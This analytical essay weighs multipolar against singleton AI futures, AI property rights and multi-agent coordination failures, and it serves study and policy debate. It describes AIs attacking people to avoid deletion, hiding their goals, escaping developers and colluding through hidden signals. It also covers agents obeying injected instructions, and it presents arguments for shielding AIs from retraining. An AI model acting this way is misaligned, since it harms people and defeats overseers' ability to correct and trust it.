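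- Containment: if most agents behave well, they can stop the few that don't.

A world with many independent powers has no single point of failure, almost by definition. It usually has no single set of values either, but *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) points out that if all advanced agents came to hold the same values, they would in effect be a singleton even though nobody commanded them. The other three claims depend on what weapons exist and how agents behave.

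### Containing a bad agent

Whether good agents can contain bad ones depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with preventing an attack or repairing the damage. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of turning out dangerous, independently of the others. The table gives the chance of disaster if one dangerous AI can cause it alone, and if it takes more than half of all AIs.

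| Number of AIs | One is enough | More than half must take part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.015% |
| 100 | 99.997% | Practically zero |

Whether adding AIs is very dangerous or very reassuring therefore depends on the kind of attack. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom gives an example in which one group of attackers is enough. Five semi-skilled people work for a year and make a germ that kills billions when released in a single place. He thinks civilisation would probably survive only a few years after this became possible, because some group somewhere would do it. By contrast, if the same number of people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive and governments would have time to respond.

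In a payment network where 100 companies each keep a copy of the accounts and more than half must approve any change, an agent that breaks into ten of them cannot steal anything, and the other 90 can disconnect the ten. It is reasonable to hope that good agents will contain bad ones here, as long as the companies really are independent. If all 100 run copies of the same AI, they share its flaws, and the network is only about as safe as that one AI.

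The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AIs to one, even if most of them are bad. In their thought experiment, each superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. With a single AI, people would have a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would be on humanity's side, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. But the badly aligned AIs would almost certainly be in the majority. The argument works only if the aligned tenth can protect people, and it probably can't if one hostile AI can make a deadly germ. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could become casualties of long wars between AIs.

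Cyberattacks probably fall between the germ and the payment network. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' fictional scenario of automated hacking. In it, defensive AI arrives about six months after the open model's safeguards fail, and small firms have to buy it from the developers of closed models. The scenario illustrates how containment could work but come months late, with the victims paying for it.

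*Defend Against Physical Threats*, another chapter of the Foresight Institute's book, takes seriously the danger of a lone attacker, which it calls "small kills all". It proposes "active shields", networks of sensors and automated enforcement that watch for dangerous uses of biotechnology and similar tools. No part of the network would trust the others, and the rest would have enough force to stop any part that went rogue. The sensors would have to observe work at the scale of molecules to tell a weapon from a medicine. The chapter concedes that this would take "almost unimaginable surveillance levels" and that people should resist it if they can.

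Such a system is hard to reconcile with minimal regulation, because somebody has to decide what the sensors look for, whom they may watch and when the machines may use force. If lone attackers can cause a catastrophe, a multipolar world may need about as much surveillance as a singleton would, though several parties would run it.

### Learning from failures

People rarely get a complicated technology right on the first try. Ten years ago, researchers could hardly have worked out how to make today's language models behave well, because nobody had seen one. They developed usable methods by training earlier systems and fixing what went wrong. Supporters of a multipolar world expect this trial and error to continue, since no single AI would be powerful enough to end it.

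This assumes that people survive the early failures and notice them. After an agent defrauds thousands of customers, the victims can sue and companies can use the evidence to improve their fraud filters, but if an agent helps release the germ in Bostrom's example, there may be nobody left to learn from it. And if an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction, people won't see the problem while they can still fix it.

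Flaws in AI systems are easier to find when there are many developers. Duettmann argues that members of the public have found flaws in released models that extensive internal testing missed, and that a single organisation would spend less on such testing than a whole industry does. But a faulty system is harder to withdraw when it has many owners, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can switch off its own model.

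Repeated correction is possible without a multipolar world, since one cautious developer could learn from a series of weak systems as long as it never gave any of them power it could not take back. Rivals help because they can replace a developer that refuses to learn. But they may also replace one that learns too slowly for the market, and competition could then weaken good values even in agents that started with them.

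### Whether agents would check one another

In their book, Miller, Peterson and Duettmann quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expects "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad one, much as most people help to contain criminals. They argue that agents have a selfish reason to do this. A small agent gets most of what it wants by trading with others, so it loses if theft and force become normal. Once an agent is nearly as large as the rest of the world, it can take what it used to buy, so it no longer has this reason.

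Small agents can also gain more by siding with an offender than by reporting it. Suppose one agent audits another's accounts and finds a theft. If it reports the theft, it earns its usual fee, but if it stays quiet, it could ask for half the stolen money. Whether it reports depends on its goals, its chance of being caught and who else is watching.

Agents may be able to make such arrangements without people noticing. The chapter describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had inside information about Microsoft. It was not allowed to reveal this, but could talk about the weather. When asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A person would have learned nothing from this, but a second AI inferred the bad news and changed its recommendation. The experiment tested whether AIs can do this when a situation invites it, so it is weak evidence about how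 often they would choose to.

One reader of *Multipolar AI is Underrated* commented that AIs with unrelated designs seem less likely to work together to deceive people. This is plausible, so ten AIs with different origins may check each other better than a million copies of one. The same reader suggested that people too weak to defeat either of two rival AIs could still decide which of them wins. People would then have something to offer both sides, but they would lose it if the AIs made peace without them.

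### Striking first

If a government believes that a rival will soon have an AI capable of taking over the world, it has a reason to attack while it still can. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann point out that the belief is dangerous even if it is false. Several countries already have nuclear weapons, so a race towards a singleton could cause a war before anyone finished building one. They conclude that the world should avoid making such a takeover look possible.

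A multipolar world removes this motive, but other reasons to strike first remain. Bostrom describes how the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to gain by going first. If some technology had made the submarines easy to find, there would still have been two powers, but whoever struck first might have escaped largely unharmed, and fear alone could have started a war. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might bring this instability back.

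Shifts in power are also dangerous. A country that is about to become much stronger may promise not to abuse its strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. Fast, uneven progress in AI would make such shifts more common, and with more powers there would be more pairs that could go to war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that fear of attack can create stability, because any state that sought dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project and so would hold back. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which collects reasons for and against this idea, notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage rivals' projects, because it has no other way to compete in AI. Having several strong developers does not reassure a nuclear power that has fallen behind all of them.

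### How long a multipolar world would last

All these benefits end if one AI gets far enough ahead to overrule the others. That depends on how long its lead is compared with the time capability takes to double. If the leader is L months ahead and capability doubles every D months, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its closest rival. With a three-month lead, it is about 1.4 times as capable if doubling takes six months and about 8,000 times as capable if doubling takes a week.

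| Lead | Doubling every six months | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.2 | 3 | 128 |
| Three months | 1.4 | 8 | About 8,000 |
| Seven months | 2.2 | 128 | Over 1 billion |

Capability has no agreed unit, so these ratios are only a rough guide. They make most sense for something countable, such as how much research an AI can do in a day. If the leader and its rivals keep doubling at the same pace, the ratio between them stays the same. It grows only if being more capable makes the leader improve faster.

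Recent leads have been about as long as those in the table. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which uses an index of model capability from the research institute Epoch AI, GPT-4 ranked first for about a year, until February 2024. The top model has changed 17 times since then, and the median model ranked first for about seven weeks. Because these figures are for models, a company overtaking its own model may count as a change. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

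The leading companies look even closer when people compare their models' answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a site where users vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503 points and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. As such ratings are usually interpreted, users would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. But models whose answers are almost equally popular could still differ greatly in their ability to hack or do research.

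Open models matter here because anyone can run them. Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public tests may therefore understate the gap. None of these figures include models that companies have built but not released.

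With leads like these, a takeover through sheer capability would require doubling times far shorter than six months. An AI may not be able to improve itself that fast. If each new model takes three months to train, a leader with a three-month head start can train only one before its rival reaches the leader's starting point. New chips and power stations take even longer to build, and so far developers have needed ever larger inputs for each further improvement. But an AI might find ways to learn without full retraining, or improve the software around the model in days, though nobody knows how far such improvements could go.

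Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a less reassuring result by considering how long an attack takes. In their simplest model, the first AI prepares an attack as soon as it can, and a second AI arrives later and prepares a defence. The first AI wins if the attack takes less time than the second AI's lag and defence combined. Suppose the attack takes 30 days. If the second AI arrives 15 days late and needs 10 days for its defence, it is ready on day 25 and survives. If it arrives 49 days late, it has already lost. A lead that looks harmless when capability doubles every six months could still decide the outcome if an attack takes only days.

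The model's assumptions favour this outcome. In the model, the second AI's defence cannot begin until that AI is ready, whereas in reality companies and governments can protect their computers years in advance with ordinary security and weaker AI. The model also rules out bargaining and, in its simplest form, has only two AIs. If there are more, the weaker ones can combine against the leader. A leader 1.4 times as capable as each of five rivals could beat any one of them but would probably lose to all five together. Their alliance would be no use against a leader 8,000 times as capable. It would also fail if the rivals did not see the danger in time or could not trust each other.

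A supporter of multipolarity might want to help those behind the leader catch up, for instance by publishing models. That reduces the leader's advantage and makes a takeover less likely. But it also gives dangerous capabilities to more people, so it is the wrong policy if a single attacker could cause a catastrophe.

### The case for a single authority

Bostrom has given the fullest argument for the opposing view, which favors what he calls a singleton. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or an AI that enforces a few basic rules and otherwise leaves people alone. Any of these could solve problems that a world of independent powers cannot. It could end arms races and stop competition from rewarding harmful traits.

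His later paper applies this to catastrophic misuse. If one laboratory could make a germ that kills billions, a single country that refused to monitor its laboratories would endanger all the others. Bostrom argues that the world would then need both extremely effective policing and an authority able to make every state take part. He doubts that states would agree on this in time. They lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades and managed only limited disarmament, and the next danger might come with only days of warning.

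The usual reply is that a single authority also concentrates error and abuse, and Bostrom accepts much of this argument. When one country adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that do better. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann add that control of a singleton would be the greatest prize in politics, so it would attract the most ruthless competitors, and that even honest officials could be blackmailed. They also cite the economist Robin Hanson's warning that if such a government destroyed itself, it could destroy civilisation too.

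Some versions of the two positions are similar. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann take the US Constitution as a model because it sets institutions against one another. A world government built on that plan could count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, which allows for a wide variety of independent agents inside it. Bostrom says his argument supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. But an authority that can inspect every laboratory on Earth could also inspect every newspaper and opposition party. Bostrom concedes that even a surveillance system kept on standby could make oppression more likely.

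The choice between many agents and one depends partly on how risks add up over time. If a multipolar world had a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance over a century would be about 63%. Someone might then accept a 30% chance that a singleton turns out badly at the start, provided it would otherwise stay safe. But a singleton that starts well can still go bad later, and if that risk were also 1% a year, creating it would bring no gain.

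A world with many agents could still create a single authority later, but a single authority might never allow a return to many agents. That is a good reason to wait, if the world would get enough warning to act. Most of Bostrom's examples are dangers that would leave too little time.

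## The argument for letting agents own property and make contracts

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann expect small agents to remain peaceful because they can get most of what they want through trade. But an agent that acts for a principal has nothing of its own to trade, and the principal can often delete it. Some writers therefore want certain agents to own themselves, so that they have something to lose.

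Agents can make contracts without owning themselves. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical start-up whose agents license other firms' inventions and close a deal with an investor. The agents need contracts to do their work, but the company can be the party that pays and gets paid. Supporters of self-ownership have to show that people would also gain from letting an agent keep money and spend it on its own goals.

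### Why each side might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that people would be safer if some AIs had legal rights. They are mainly concerned with misaligned AIs of moderate power, which are roughly as capable as a human. People might fail to control such an AI, but it couldn't count on winning a fight with them.

Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares only some of its goals has good reason to retrain or delete it, because the same computers could run a better model. An AI that can plan ahead will expect this. Being deleted would hinder almost any goal it has, so it has a reason to disable people first. The company benefits from replacing the AI, but the public shares the risk that it fights back.

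Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. For humans, attacking includes shutting AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AIs, it means anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

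If people attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave them alone, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help, because they already expect people to delete them.

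The order of the payoffs matters more than their size. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking is better than defending, and that the winner takes whatever survives. If a successful attack were worth only 2,500, less than peace, neither side would have a reason to attack unless it expected the other to. They acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

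### How trade could keep the peace

Courts can enforce small contracts between people and AIs, but a treaty between the two sides would not solve the problem, because whoever broke it and won would leave no court to enforce it. Under a contract, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, which it could use for its own goals. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it would gain from a successful attack.

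This result holds only if the sides are very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. The break-even discount is 0.06% per trade, which is about 20% a year if the sides trade daily but only about 3% if they trade weekly.

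The model also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however late the attack comes. In reality, trade would make both sides richer and leave more to seize. Each side's incentive to keep the peace depends on whether future trade is worth more than everything the other side now owns, so past trades do not guarantee peace.

Even when both sides would gain more from peace, each has to trust the other. A side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, so a side that expects an attack should attack too. If trade is worth 5,001, an AI should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that people will do the same. If trade is worth 6,000, it needs to be 50% sure, and at 14,000 only 10%. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while AIs are still weak, to show that people intend to cooperate.

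They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but the people in these studies needed similar things and could not copy themselves. Trade also failed to prevent war between Britain and Germany in 1914.

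The game has only two players, so it poorly represents a world of many independent agents. Salib and Goldstein defend the two-player model by suggesting that the first human-level AI might crowd out others, and that its copies might act as a single agent. If agents have different goals, humans could be at peace with most of them and still be in conflict with some.

### Which rights would help

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the basic private-law rights that companies already have:

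- Contract: an AI can enforce a deal, so it has a reason to make one.
- Property: nobody can simply take what it earned.
- Tort, the right to sue over harm: nobody can extract better terms by threatening to destroy it.

A right not to be deleted or retrained would not be enough by itself. Suppose a successful attack is worth 5,000, and people exploit an AI but have to treat it well enough that it gets 1,500, which leaves them 3,500. This arrangement is stable because the AI would rather obey than get 1,000 from a war, and people would rather exploit it than get 3,000 by leaving it alone. But if a successful attack is worth only 3,999, no split is stable, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000. People also give something up whenever they respect such a right, so AIs would doubt that people would respect it for long. AIs could more easily trust people to keep trading,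 because both sides profit from trade.

Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs rights to self-improvement, copying and broad privacy would make people less safe. An AI could use these rights to become much stronger, or to hide that it was doing so. They take no firm position on political rights, noting that foreign companies can often trade and sue without being able to vote.

Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. AIs might have to record how they use computing power, share copies of their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and get human oversight before improving themselves. The law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. This would be substantial regulation, since most of these rules would apply only to AIs. In an earlier draft, Salib and Goldstein wrote that the best solution would instead be to delay powerful agents until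 developers could make them reliably safe, but they doubted that such a ban would work worldwide.

### Barnett's practical argument

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, builds on their work in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects AIs with independent goals to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. These AIs might try to escape from their developers or persuade people to free them. If people respond only by tightening control, an AI has good reason to hide its goals, since revealing them could get it deleted. If the law let it pursue those goals openly, it would have less reason to deceive people.

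Barnett gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If it is about as capable as a human, theft and fraud are risky, because getting caught would stop production. If it can own property, it can instead buy wire and a machine. Barnett thinks most misaligned AIs would be in a similar position, though not those that value stealing for its own sake. He also thinks the policy would have little downside if AIs turned out to be aligned, since they could give their income to people.

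In the forum discussion, Steven Byrnes compared letting AIs own property to stopping burglary by handing burglars the money. An AI that can own property may make more paperclips than one that can't, but it might make even more if it could also start a pandemic that killed its human competitors. Wherever the law draws the line, some AIs will gain by secretly crossing it. Byrnes added that human society works partly because most people never seriously look for ways to get away with theft or murder. If nearly everyone did, including the police and judges, keeping order would be much harder.

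Barnett replied that people mostly follow rules because cheating tends to fail. When cheating works, as when students use ChatGPT to write their essays, it spreads until institutions adapt. He expects capable AIs to learn the same lesson. But institutions adapt after the damage is visible, and although that is soon enough to deal with essay cheating, it would be much too late for a pandemic.

Byrnes shows that rights would not end deception, but Barnett's argument requires only that they reduce it. An AI with savings and a legal income has more to lose from a crime, and an AI that won't be deleted for having odd goals has less reason to hide them. But it would still hide any plan that people would stop. Rights would therefore reduce deception more among AIs with harmless goals than among dangerous ones.

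Others in the discussion proposed less drastic ways to get the same benefit. Developers could store unwanted AIs instead of deleting them, and reward them later if they had cooperated. Or they could pay AIs for their work while monitoring them closely, much as a bank pays its tellers and still guards against theft. Barnett, who sees control and rights as compatible, objected that a promise of payment means little if nobody has to keep it. He compared a stored AI to a person created in a laboratory by aliens who threaten to freeze her if she disagrees with them. A promise to revive and compensate her later would hardly reassure her. A commenter who works on AI control agreed that legal rights would make payment more credible, but added that governments can also take rights away, especially from someone unpopular.

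### Barnett's moral argument

Barnett's moral argument does not depend on whether people benefit. He believes moral consideration should depend on the kind of mind something has, not on whether it is made of cells or silicon. If an AI can form lasting preferences and plan for the future as well as a human adult, it seems arbitrary to him to put human preferences first. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, which judges actions by how well they satisfy preferences, so he doesn't think an AI has to feel pleasure or pain to deserve freedom.

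Barnett compares AIs to children. People let children grow up, become legally free and sometimes gain great power, though nobody can be sure what they will do with it. He also asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and forcibly rewrite any preference that gets in the way. Most people would be horrified, yet he thinks this closely resembles what many researchers hope to do with AI.

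The comparison with children is a good argument against denying freedom to a mind merely because it is artificial. But children grow up slowly, have one body each and eventually die, while an AI could multiply overnight. These differences don't depend on what a mind is made of. A digital copy of a human mind could multiply just as fast, and it would be reasonable to limit its copying too. Barnett partly agrees. He says that people know far more about how children turn out than about how AIs will, and that this justifies extending freedom gradually.

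The comparison to an engineered child also assumes a mind that already exists. Mistreating such a mind may be wrong, but that does not oblige anyone to create one. Developers could try to build AIs that don't want independence. The comparison is a strong objection to overriding preferences an AI already has, but a weaker objection to building an AI that never had them. One commenter suggested that developers study how preferences first form in training, so they can avoid instilling a preference and then reversing it.

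The moral and practical arguments support different rights. If AIs have rights only because this makes people safer, people may withhold the right to self-copy, or cancel the other rights in an emergency. Either step would need much more justification if AIs are owed freedom as adults are. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) avoids the question of what AIs are owed. It treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that society can attach to an AI to settle conflicts between people. On that view, an AI could be answerable for its debts without having any claim to freedom.

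### Trading with a much stronger agent

An AI that is better than people at everything may still gain from trading with them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Her accountant takes twice as long but charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because she can earn $500 in that half hour. Similarly, an AI short of computing power might hire people to maintain its servers so it could use its chips for something more valuable.

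This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI limited by energy might prefer to seize the power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would overcome the shortage, perhaps by helping to develop fusion power. But it would still have to leave people alone until the new power stations were running.

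Even if peace continues, its terms may get worse for people. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more. If the AIs instead had a 95% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 5%, they could expect about 90% from fighting and would accept peace only if it left people with less than 10%. Byrnes similarly said that a negotiated settlement with much stronger AIs could amount to extortion.

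Barnett answered that people would probably be better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth. Even a less-than-ideal outcome might give everyone a comfortable retirement. He also argued that weak groups are rarely worth attacking, since hunter-gatherers today almost never stand in anyone's way. But farmers and ranchers took most of hunter-gatherers' land because they wanted it, whether or not the inhabitants were a threat. Barnett thinks people would do better than wild animals do today, because people can negotiate and might enhance their own minds. He adds that AIs might protect weaker minds because they expect newer AIs to overtake them one day. That expectation gives them a reason to protect older AIs, but not necessarily people.

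### Enforcing the rights

Rights are useful only while someone can enforce them, and AIs have as much reason to worry about this as people do. At first, people would control the courts and could cancel the AIs' rights whenever those rights became inconvenient. Later, AIs might be strong enough to ignore the courts.

Salib and Goldstein answer that the law coordinates millions of people who would otherwise act separately. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract unless the law requires her to, and most officials follow the law once it exists. Governments also have a reason not to tax foreign companies out of business, because they would lose the benefits of trade. But governments sometimes give up those benefits. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, even though this made foreigners reluctant to do business with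 Portuguese traders.

People would also want to be able to stop an AI that became dangerous. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights need not prevent this, because legal systems already balance rights against one another and use due process to decide when to override them. An AI with rights might even be easier to stop, just as police find a cooperative suspect easier to deal with than a minefield, even though only the suspect has rights.

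But due process takes time, and an AI might copy itself in minutes. Courts would probably have to let officials pause the AI before its hearing. An AI could accept that if it expected a fair hearing and knew the pause would end if it won. If officials could extend the pause indefinitely, the AI would be in much the same position as Barnett's frozen prisoner.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger protection. An AI would own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist, and these rights would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. They are meant to make the AI's existence secure enough that it would find a violent takeover inefficient. But an AI may want far more than to exist, such as to make more paperclips, and security alone wouldn't achieve that. Such strong rights would also weaken ordinary penalties. If an AI caused $10 million of damage and owned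 only its weights and protected computing power, its victims would have nothing to claim.

### Copying and the ownership of property

Agents that can copy themselves could end up with most property without breaking any law. Suppose they start with 0.1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while people's grows by 3%. After about 30 years, agents own half of all wealth. After 60 years, people are nearly six times as rich as when they started but own less than 0.1% of the total. These growth rates are only illustrative, but agents would eventually own almost everything if their wealth kept growing faster than people's by any fixed margin.

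Barnett might not see this as a loss. He distinguishes peaceful disempowerment, in which people's share shrinks while their lives improve, from violent disempowerment, and compares the peaceful kind to immigration that benefits natives and newcomers. The example supports his view only if six times the wealth buys six times as much. People might find manufactured goods and medicine very cheap but still have to bid against agents for land and electricity.

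One commenter worried that a huge population of agents with some rights would press for more, eventually including the vote, and could then repeal the laws that protected people's property. The commenter concluded that people should not grant agents any rights in the first place. This worry connects agents' self-ownership to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation.

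Barnett replied that population growth usually benefits those already there, particularly owners of capital, and that scarcity would make new agents more expensive to run. He added that human population growth is also a problem in the very long run, since at 1% a year the population would multiply by more than 10^43 in 10,000 years. If necessary, he said, societies could limit the number of both people and AIs. But AIs could reach such limits in years instead of millennia, so the law would have to be ready much sooner. The commenter also pointed out an externality that prices might not correct, because whoever creates an agent may profit from it today, while the resources it claims later leave less for everyone else.

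Salib and Goldstein avoid much of this by denying AIs a right to copy themselves without oversight. The limit would have to apply to developers as well, or an agent could pay a company to make the copies. Courts would also need to know whether two copies were the same owner. Otherwise an agent could avoid a fine by moving its money to a copy. Special corporate forms might help with this problem.

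### Whether present systems have interests to protect

Barnett accepts that today's AI systems may have nothing that self-ownership would protect. He describes current language models as short-lived "input-output machines" without stable preferences or long-term plans, and says that neither the threat of punishment nor the promise of freedom would influence them. His proposal is for later systems, which he expects to have lasting goals as they gain longer memories and more training in pursuing objectives.

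Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs private-law rights once they can reliably use them for their own benefit. They compare present AIs to children, whose contracts most American states do not enforce because children would agree to foolish bargains. In the market experiment by Bansal and colleagues, some agents obeyed hidden instructions to pay a cheating business, and an agent that did this with its own money would soon lose it all.

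It may be hard to tell when an AI has developed real interests. Salib and Goldstein prefer to judge AIs by their behaviour because it is easier to observe than consciousness. But developers shape that behaviour. Commenters on Barnett's essay warned that if an AI objected to its work, the company might train it to stop, perhaps without anyone noticing. An AI might also ask for freedom because its training data contains many stories about robots that do.

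Another commenter suggested giving rights to something more stable than a model, such as a company-like entity with its own charter, history and bank accounts. It could change language models much as a firm replaces its staff. This would give people a lasting party to sue. But its goals would come from whoever wrote the charter, so a person could set up an entity that served her interests, declare that it owned itself and deny responsibility for what it did.

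## Coordination failures and collusion among agents

Trade and legal rights might keep agents from attacking people, but agents that obey every law can still do damage through the way they deal with one another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort these failures by what the agents want and whether other people would want them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: the agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together.
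- Conflict: the agents' goals partly differ, and they miss a result that would have been better for some of them and worse for none.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate when they should be competing, and somebody else pays for it.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two driving agents built on GPT-3.5. They trained one on American rules, under which cars move right to let an ambulance pass, and the other on Indian rules, under which cars move left. The two agents failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while agents without this training failed in two.

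AI agents could come into conflict over something as ordinary as dinner reservations. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user choose later. If every diner's assistant did this, the restaurants would all look fully booked while many of their tables stood empty.

Pricing software may have led to collusion among German petrol stations, many of which began using it in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations. The estimate comes from Stephanie Assad and her co-authors, who found the increase only where both stations had adopted the software. They had to infer adoption from sudden changes in pricing, so the evidence is indirect.

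Agents with the same goal have no reason to mislead each other, so miscoordination should become rarer as they get better at communicating. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that conflict and collusion are harder to fix because they can be the best choice for each agent, whatever its safety training. More capable agents may even be better at finding such choices.

### A game about checking agents' work

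Suppose two firms sell tax returns prepared by AI agents. Each can pay a person to check the returns or skip the check and charge less. The table shows what each firm earns per round.

| | Firm B checks | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A checks | 3 each | A 1, B 4 |
| Firm A skips | A 4, B 1 | 2 each |

A firm that skips checking while its rival checks takes customers from that rival. If both skip, neither gains customers, and mistakes make people trust the whole trade less. But firm A earns 1 more by skipping, whether or not firm B skips, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both checked. This is a social dilemma between the owners, so it would arise even if the agents did exactly what they were told. The table also leaves out the clients, who have to pay for the mistakes in their returns.

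The firms may do better if they meet repeatedly. Suppose A checks until B skips once, and then never checks again. By skipping, B gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so it does at least as well by checking if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. An average penalty of more than 1 for skipping would also work, if a court could identify the firm that skipped.

Retaliation requires A to know whether B really checked, which is hard to see from outside. It also works poorly in a large market. If one of 100 firms skips the check, a firm that retaliates by skipping too also hurts the 98 others that did nothing wrong. This kind of cooperation could therefore be harder to sustain in a future with many agents than in one with a few.

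### Sharing a resource

Agents can also face a social dilemma when they share a limited resource. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that provides a team of agents with a fixed daily pool of credits for paid software. Each agent can do its own task better by using more credits, but if they all do so, the pool runs out before the day's work is finished.

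In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues used a simulation called GovSim to test how AI agents share a limited resource. In one scenario, five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately choose how much to catch, then see what the others caught and talk about it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons.

The agents can catch 10 tons each per month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and they empty it in the third. Each agent ends up with 32 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught in a year.

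Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for 12 months in eight of 15 runs. Most models never did, and several ruined the resource in the first month. Agents did better when they could talk, and much better when the researchers told them what would happen if everyone took too much, which suggests that many had failed to foresee the collapse. Greed also led to collapse. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the number of successful runs fell from eight to five.

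In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing scenario and confirmed that large models could preserve the lake, while smaller ones failed without the reminder. They also found that strong models could get weaker ones in the same group to behave more like them. This is encouraging for a world in which people use many different agents, but only if the stronger agents are the restrained ones.

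Newer models still fail in similar experiments. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, in a variant of GovSim where an agent that catches too little and has no savings starves. Each group of five agents needed 35 units of fish per round, and the lake could supply 50, but only 21 of 40 groups got through 12 rounds without anyone starving. When agents could propose and vote on their own laws, 30 groups succeeded, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules differ too much from those of the original GovSim to compare success rates directly.

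Self-government helped far less when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, where the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 units per round, only one of 40 groups with their own laws succeeded. With extended reasoning, 11 groups succeeded, all by voting members out. Another 11 succeeded when they started with a shared reserve, and ten of those kept all five members.

Collapse can be avoidable even when a resource is scarce. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested four copies of a model that shared an energy reserve without communicating. Each was told to protect its own electricity supply. Copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, they drew the reserve down until it refilled more slowly, which reduced their own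 later supply.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round's supply 5% less than the previous round's. The agents therefore needed only more patience, not more generosity, and better planning might be enough to achieve that.

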